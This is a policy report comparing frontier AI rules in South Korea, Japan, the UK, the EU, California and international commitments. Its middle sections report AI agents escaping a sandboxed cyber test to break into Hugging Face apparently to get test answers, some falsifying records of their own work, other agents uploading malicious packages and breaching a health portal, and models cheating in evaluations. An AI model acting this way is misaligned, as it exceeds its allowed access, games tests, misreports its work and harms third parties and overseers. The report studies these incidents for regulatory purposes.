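Article 32 contains the safety duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes. A company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The article does not require the ministry's approval before training or release.

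Most models above the threshold come from abroad, so the Act requires larger foreign companies without a Korean office to name a local representative. In the draft decree, as Mondaq summarizes it, a company had to do so if it met any one of these conditions:

- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million);
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million);
- an average of 1 million daily users in Korea over three months.

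The leading American developers would easily meet the first condition. The representative gives the ministry someone in Seoul to send demands to, but is much less help against a developer that trains a dangerous model abroad and sells nothing in Korea.

The ministry has stronger legal powers than the Act's reputation suggests. If it suspects a violation, Article 40 lets it demand documents, send officials into a company's offices and order the company to stop or correct the violation. California's SB 53 gives officials no such right of entry. But if a company refuses, the maximum fine is 30 million won, a little over $20,000. A company that neglects its Article 32 duties can be fined only if the ministry issues an order and the company disobeys it.

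Even these fines are on hold until January 2027, when the ministry's grace period for companies ends. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, has asked for more time. According to a December 2026 report in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, the federation argues that fines would cause confusion while the detailed criteria are unsettled, and smaller companies and start-ups also say they are not ready.

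Some of the confusion about South Korea's AI Basic Act is justified. A lawyer quoted in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) said it was unclear which companies had which duties, and that the law had too few procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI agent causes an accident. The second problem matters more for catastrophic risk. A frontier developer can work out whether its training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but an agent accident may involve the developer, the company that built the agent and the customer who gave it access to a system.

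South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes defence and national security. In November 2026 the national AI strategy committee decided to prepare separate legislation for those two areas and, in other areas, to amend existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Korea could therefore add treaty duties to the Act fairly easily, but it would need another law to apply them to military projects.

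### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament approved its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect a week later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. The government's main worry was that Japan was "lagging behind in AI development and use", as an official Cabinet Office outline puts it. The outline also gives many citizens' concern about the technology as a reason for the law.

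The Act is mostly a plan for the government itself. The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has four chapters, covering general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan and a strategic headquarters. Japanese statutes normally put penalties in a separate chapter, and the Act has no such chapter. The prime minister chairs the headquarters, and every cabinet minister is a member. This gives AI policy political weight, but ministers cannot use the Act to license a model or halt a training run.

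Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use or development of AI has harmed people's rights, and can give companies guidance, advice and information. The Act gives officials no right to search an office and sets no fine for withholding documents, so what some coverage, including CoinGeek's, described as a new power to investigate AI firms is a weak one.

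If a company ignores the guidance, the government's main remaining option is to name it publicly. The Act has no separate article on naming, so officials would have to treat it as a way of providing information. Naming can work well against a Japanese company that values its reputation and deals with the same ministries every year, but it would probably work less well against a foreign developer with few Japanese customers. The government indicated in parliament that the Act should apply to foreign companies too, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, but officials would have the same weak tools against them.

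The Act has no compute threshold and no duty to report training runs or incidents, so Japan would need a new law to carry out a treaty on catastrophic risk. Until then, it could use Article 13, which requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms. Japan could turn an agreed testing standard into guidance within months, and many companies would probably follow it, but a treaty partner could not count on all of them to do so.

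### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. Existing laws cover many uses of AI, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to bring more chatbots under rules on illegal content. For catastrophic risk, the government relies mainly on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The AI minister told Parliament in October that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

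AISI tests models before release, with the developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers can fix these before releasing the model. Safety organisations in other countries have adopted AISI's testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar institutes.

In July 2026, UK AISI published results that bear on how far a treaty could rely on tests. It found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, so an inspector who reads only the final score may misjudge what a model can do. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. AISI's specialists have also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, and few regulators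 with formal powers have seen as much of a company's safeguards.

AISI has no legal means of keeping this access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. About two weeks later, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

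British ministers and officials responded by talking to the developers and the US government, including at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. By 11 October the Trump administration had dropped its request that developers not share models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that AISI had kept its access and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name any OpenAI or Anthropic model.

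The dispute lasted only a few weeks, but a developer can release a model in that time. The dispute also shows that a company's goodwill is not enough when its own government objects.

### Plans for a British law

British governments have for years considered giving the tests a legal basis. Tech Monitor reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, planned a bill to make the voluntary agreements binding and the institute independent of his department. No such bill had become law by late 2026. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which lists the government's planned bills, mentioned no further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

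The UK government became more open to legislation after AI agents got past the limits of several security tests. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a statutory version (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In September the government refused to support the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, MP Alex Sobel's proposal to ban the development of superintelligent AI. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were exploring narrower national security measures. By October the government was promising to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

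New powers are most likely to come from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. The government presents the bill as protection for essential services such as hospitals and water. It was considering rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses, and then proposed an additional clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Such powers would go well beyond the government's stated aim. The clause's effect will depend on its final wording and on whether ministers use it against developers or only against suppliers to essential services.

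The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British system, including no legal powers to access models or halt their deployment, no mandatory incident reports, and weak controls on training and internal deployment. The committee adds that nothing guarantees action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The government does not have to accept its recommendations.

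### Do light rules keep companies cooperative?

Supporters of light rules argue that companies share more when they do not fear punishment. AISI's record gives this some support, because a developer that lets outsiders attack its internal monitors shows them its weaknesses, and it might show fewer if the same people could fine it. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, praised the Korean government for spending the Act's first year on guidance instead of penalties. AWS also said that differing national rules discourage investment. It sells AI services in Korea, so it benefits from the lenient first year.

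Some critics think even South Korea's law is too burdensome. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, objects to the compute threshold and to reports that describe a company's procedures rather than its systems' performance. The objection to the reports is sound, since a company can document a thorough process and still release a dangerous model. But judging performance requires testing the model, and therefore some right of access to it.

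The opposite view is that a state with only voluntary arrangements has nothing to enforce when cooperation stops. The events of September 2026 support this view, because AISI nearly lost early access to some of the most important models even though it had done nothing to lose the companies' trust.

A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government told a company not to comply, the company might delay its British release. The law would have more force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A legal right of access that AISI rarely used would probably be the best arrangement, because companies could keep cooperating informally while knowing they could not refuse. For models built in the United States, this right would work reliably only if the US government had also agreed to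 let them be tested abroad.

### What these countries could offer an agreement

South Korea and Japan have far more influence over AI hardware than over AI models. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to advanced AI chips. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and some of the equipment, that chipmakers need to print the finest circuits.

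Under an agreement, both countries could refuse to supply states or companies that broke its rules. They could also report how much memory they sell. If each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory, as Nvidia's B200 does, 8 million stacks are enough for at most 1 million chips. Inspectors could compare that limit with the number of chips data centres had declared, in addition to using any checks built into the chips themselves.

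These powers would come from trade law. Japan used such powers in 2023, when it began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. A treaty partner that looked only at Japan's AI Promotion Act would therefore underestimate what Japan could enforce. The main obstacle is that Korean and Japanese companies would lose sales and China might retaliate.

The testing institutes could provide staff and methods that most countries lack. An international network of them met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices, which an agreement could build on. China may not accept British testers as neutral, though, when they assess Chinese models jointly with an American agency. The United Kingdom could address this in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use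 that year to secure a global convention on AI safety.

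## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026 under European and American law

On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. The models left that environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to get the answers to the test.

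The agents ran on two models. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the research model had the "broadest confirmed role". Anthropic and Google have reported similar cases. In each, a model under test got into the systems of three outside organisations.

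Nobody was hurt and the financial damage seems to have been limited. But the models escaped their developer's control, which is one of the dangers that frontier AI laws are supposed to address.

### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

The EU's AI Act imposes its duties on companies that place a general-purpose model "on the market". Article 3 defines this as supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, but this exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

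Read literally, the Act does not cover OpenAI's internal model, because OpenAI had not supplied it to anyone. The exception for real-world testing may not change that. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exception applies when a model escapes a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI had not planned to test the model on Hugging Face.

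Andrš argues that the Act may still bind companies whose models never reach the public. The European Commission's guidance partly supports this, because it already covers some internal use. For example, an internal model that wrote much of a commercial model's code might count as essential to a product for others. Andrš thinks the question matters most for AI that builds its own successors, because companies often do that work internally.

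The Commission told MLex that internal use, including tests like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, "might" count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU would need to update the Act if the exclusion does cover escaped models.

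Some lawyers take the middle position that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of development, and only enforcement has to wait until launch. This fits the Commission's statement that a provider's duties begin with the large pre-training run. But it does not cover a model that the company never plans to sell, like the one that played the largest role in the July incident.

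*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models and code alongside a paper may fall under the Act, despite its stated aim of not interfering with science. Under the literal reading, a university group could have duties under the Act while a company that kept a far more dangerous model to itself had none. The EU's legislators can hardly have wanted that, but a court might still decide that it must follow the wording.

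Even if the Act applies, the Commission has less power over an unreleased model. Article 93 allows it to request restrictions and recalls, but a model that was never on sale cannot be recalled. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest measure. The first claim seems wrong given Article 93, but fines probably are the strongest measure for internal models.

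### Did OpenAI have to report the incident?

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this duty covered the July incident but might not cover the next one.

The first difficulty is that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not for the models inside them. The definition lists:

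- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm to property is the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover what happened to Hugging Face, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects. The definition by itself would therefore not have required a report.

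The Commission's guidelines go further and treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, as does the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. One of the guidelines' examples is "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so a breach can apparently count even when the model is the attacker. Neither document is binding, but Bastians and Herbosch find this interpretation convincing because reporting is meant to tell the regulator about dangers it cannot see for itself. They also consider the breach serious. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 of them joined the attack, and some falsified the records of their own work.

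The Act requires a report only if the incident involves a model it covers. In the July incident, that model was probably GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale by the time the agents compromised Hugging Face. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI also had to describe what the internal model did. The internal model could not have triggered the duty by itself, so if OpenAI had run the same test with that model alone, it might not have had to tell the AI Office anything.

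OpenAI told the AI Office about the July incident but filed no formal report about an earlier one in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages, some of them malicious, to RubyGems, a public software library. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the omission in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Soares writes that the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require one, which gives companies an argument for not reporting.

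### The Commission's questions

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. In October the Office sent formal information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to a Bloomberg article cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

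The Commission's additional questions in November were broader. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That answer may matter more than the details of any one breach, because a company cannot report an incident its monitoring misses.

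In early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although several news reports call this an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. They said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would avoid part of the dispute over reporting, since the duty to assess risks covers risks from a model's development. The Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the models. OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened in July, before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect on 2 August.

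### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require injury, death or enormous damage, none of which the July incident caused.

The fourth kind is deception by a model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through its conditions one by one:

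1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding about falsified records makes this condition easier to meet.
2. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met too.
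3. The incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an attack with limited damage is a long way from one that kills dozens of people.

The third condition defeats much of the purpose of reporting. Officials need details to judge whether an incident points to a larger danger, but the company has to make that judgment before it is required to report any. Even then, SB 53 requires little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain" description. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would probably not have required a report either if they had been in force.

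Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. That bill's definition of a reportable incident would have fit the July events better, because it included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, and did not require an injury. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about the size of the risk.

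In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. According to Constantin, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition closely matches the Hugging Face breach, but it would not clearly cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research.

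The state's plans go well beyond OpenAI's request. In September Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed officials to study a wider definition of reportable incidents, including loss of control, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. California could also cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

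These are still proposals. *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in December Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare to carry out new AI rules quickly. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide what becomes law. Until then, California's main legal response is the Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI under older laws.

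### What the federal government could do

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has escaped a test. CAISI could ask OpenAI for details under their voluntary agreement but could not force it to answer.

The FBI can investigate a computer intrusion, but prosecutors would struggle to turn this one into a criminal case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's staff had tried to keep their models off the internet, which suggests they did not intend any such access. The law's provision on recklessly caused damage also requires intentional access. The legal research group LawAI sees a plausible case for applying the law anyway and thinks prosecutors should test it. It also wants Congress to pass legislation covering developers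 who recklessly let their agents break into other people's systems.

As far as is publicly known, no federal agency had penalised OpenAI over the incident by early December. The White House Accord includes a promise to stop models from launching cyberattacks, but none of its commitments requires a company to tell the government when its controls fail.

### Lessons for an international agreement

An agreement that took effect only when a company released a model would have the same gap as the AI Act. The most capable models are often internal, and developers sometimes test them with fewer safeguards to find out what they can do. Safety duties would therefore need to start no later than training and continue through internal deployment.

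A compute threshold may not be enough to decide which incidents must be reported. Public information does not show whether OpenAI's internal model was above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* would instead require any company that had trained a frontier model to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including those still in training. The duty would be triggered by observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or the theft of an unreleased model, whether or not any harm follows. Governments are much more likely to agree on whether a cyberattack happened than on whether it "materially increased" a risk.

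Finding out that an incident has happened is harder. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible only when OpenAI disclosed it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that recent incidents became public through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. OpenAI also voluntarily let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate the breach. GovAI considers such investigations useful but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

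Harsh penalties could make companies less willing to report incidents. GovAI, like Bastians and Herbosch, therefore suggests a "safe harbour", which aviation already uses to protect people who report their own mistakes. The protection should probably not extend to a company that ignored earlier warnings, because it could then repeat the same failure and be excused each time.

The affected country may also be the last to learn of an incident. After discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government health portal in June, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. A treaty could require each country to name an office that receives such reports at any hour, and require developers to notify that office directly. Regulators could share the confidential details afterwards. Article 78(5) of the AI Act already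 allows the Commission to exchange such information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

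## International commitments on AI so far

States and companies have made many international promises about AI. Only one of the main ones is a treaty that sets requirements for national law, and by late 2026 too few states had ratified it for it to take effect. The others are political statements and company pledges, which no court or inspector enforces.

| Commitment | Who has joined | New national law required? | Who checks? |
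|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 21 signatories, of which only the EU has ratified | Yes, where existing rules fall short | National oversight bodies, with reports to the other parties |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies | No | No official body |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | 9 governments and 9 companies, by the Dutch government's list | No | No official body |
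| Joint statement at the UN (September 2026) | 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | No | No official body |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The United States and China | No | No official body |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures that give effect to it (Council of Europe, 2024). A country whose laws already do this does not have to pass new ones.

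These measures must identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, they must require testing before a system's first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Under Article 26, it must have at least one independent oversight body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This oversight requirement could bring real change in a country like Japan, whose AI Promotion Act gives officials no power to compel companies to act.

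The Council of Europe's AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, which it does not describe, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The convention therefore adds little to what frontier developers already have to do in Europe.

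The convention does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's July test fell within the exception for testing once its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The exception would be much harder to apply to a dangerous model that stayed inside the company's systems.

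The convention has no compute threshold and does not mention weapons or loss of control. A government could cite it to justify strict rules on frontier AI, because an AI disaster that killed thousands of people would affect their human rights. But a government that preferred light rules could probably comply too.

Each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

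A country with a federal system may also limit its duties through a reservation. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the convention would bind the federal government, but on matters that belong to the states, the federal government might only have to inform the states and encourage them to act.

The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The signatories include the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. A signature alone does not bind a state to carry out the convention. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database showed no other ratification in October.

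The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until April 2027. China, which took no part in the drafting, could join only after the convention took effect, and only if all the parties agreed to invite it.

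### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

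The companies' record on the first promise is mixed. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, the nonprofit METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework. They included the leading American developers but not Zhipu. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It then missed the date it had set for the final version, which it published in August.

Companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking this promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and no official body could settle the disagreement.

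The promise to hold back a dangerous model is even harder to check, because each company sets its own limit and decides whether a model has crossed it. If a company has never announced cancelling a model, outsiders can't tell whether it held one back without saying so or never had one that crossed its limit.

The commitments companies made in Seoul required no new laws, but lawmakers later made part of them binding. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both call for a safety framework much like the one the companies promised. SB 53 does not include the promise to hold back a model, so in California that promise binds a company only if the company puts it in its own framework.

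In 2023 the G7, a group of large democracies, began the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own reports on how they follow the code. Readers can compare the reports, but the OECD does not test the companies' models.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) gives the full text and lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

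Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. Her list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. The two lists may date from different times. The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Google and Meta did not sign, though both had signed the White House Accord in September.

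In the Call's most specific promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model they control, including during training and internal use. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have legally required something similar.

The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing practices, so a company could probably keep this promise without changing what it does.

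All the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would help governments that cannot test frontier models themselves. The signatories also commit to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but in vaguer terms. They only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious failures of control and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

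Two of the promises depend on national law. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but British and Japanese law set no binding safety standards for frontier developers. Governments also promise whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A government can open a hotline without a new law, but it usually needs a statute to stop employers from firing people who use it.

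The Call sets no deadlines. The French AI safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's publication that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The lack of shared limits seems more serious, because two companies could both keep every promise in the Call even if one released a model that the other considered far too dangerous.

Countries are also making small bilateral arrangements. Three days after the Paris meeting, Britain and Norway committed to explore closer cooperation on AI, which could include sharing good practice in testing. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law.

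### Appeals at the United Nations

Leaders and ministers of 20 countries issued a joint statement during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists them, along with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or South Korea.

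The statement calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. Making testing mandatory for every company would require governments to pass laws, and the statement does not commit them to do so.

It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would need to know when a model had crossed a threshold. Unless national laws required developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, the institution would depend on developers to volunteer the information.

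On 23 September the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

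Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to assess and verify the capabilities of frontier AI. The ban would be easier to agree on, since a treaty already prohibits the weapons themselves, but verification would do more to reduce distrust between states.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November he asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can propose a text and convene meetings but cannot make a state negotiate or change its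 laws.

### The American objection

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He promised to encourage the technology and "not rein it in", but said his government would watch it closely and try to keep the American lead in a safe and responsible way.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had made the same argument to the Security Council a year earlier, in September 2025. He said the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, and argued that a good future with AI depended on the independence and sovereignty of nations rather than on bureaucratic management.

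This is mainly an objection to an international authority over American companies. An agreement that left enforcement to each country's regulator would avoid much of that objection. However, the United States would then need a regulator with power over its own companies, and Trump has opposed the federal legislation that would create one.

### Washington and Beijing

Despite the objection, Trump dealt with China directly. Three days after his speech, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work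 on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

Neither of the quoted announcements defines an incident or sets a time limit for reporting one. The channel needs no new law, but it would be much more useful if companies were legally required to report incidents to their governments. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI has escaped a test, so the White House might have nothing to tell Beijing until the company chose to disclose it. Chinese officials could have the same problem, because China's filing system for AI services does not cover models that stay inside a company.

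Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

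The three accounts do not contradict one another, but Bessent's goes furthest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. Bessent's version would extend the principle to every military decision made with AI. Without a written text of this broader commitment, neither government could easily hold the other to it.

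### The EU's push and Canada's board

The EU hopes that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections will make a global pact easier to reach. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, von der Leyen said that working with the new Congress was a chance to discuss global AI governance but would take time. Virkkunen, her vice president for technology, said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

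The election probably helps less with a treaty than with American domestic law, because the president negotiates with other countries and Congress cannot make him start negotiations.

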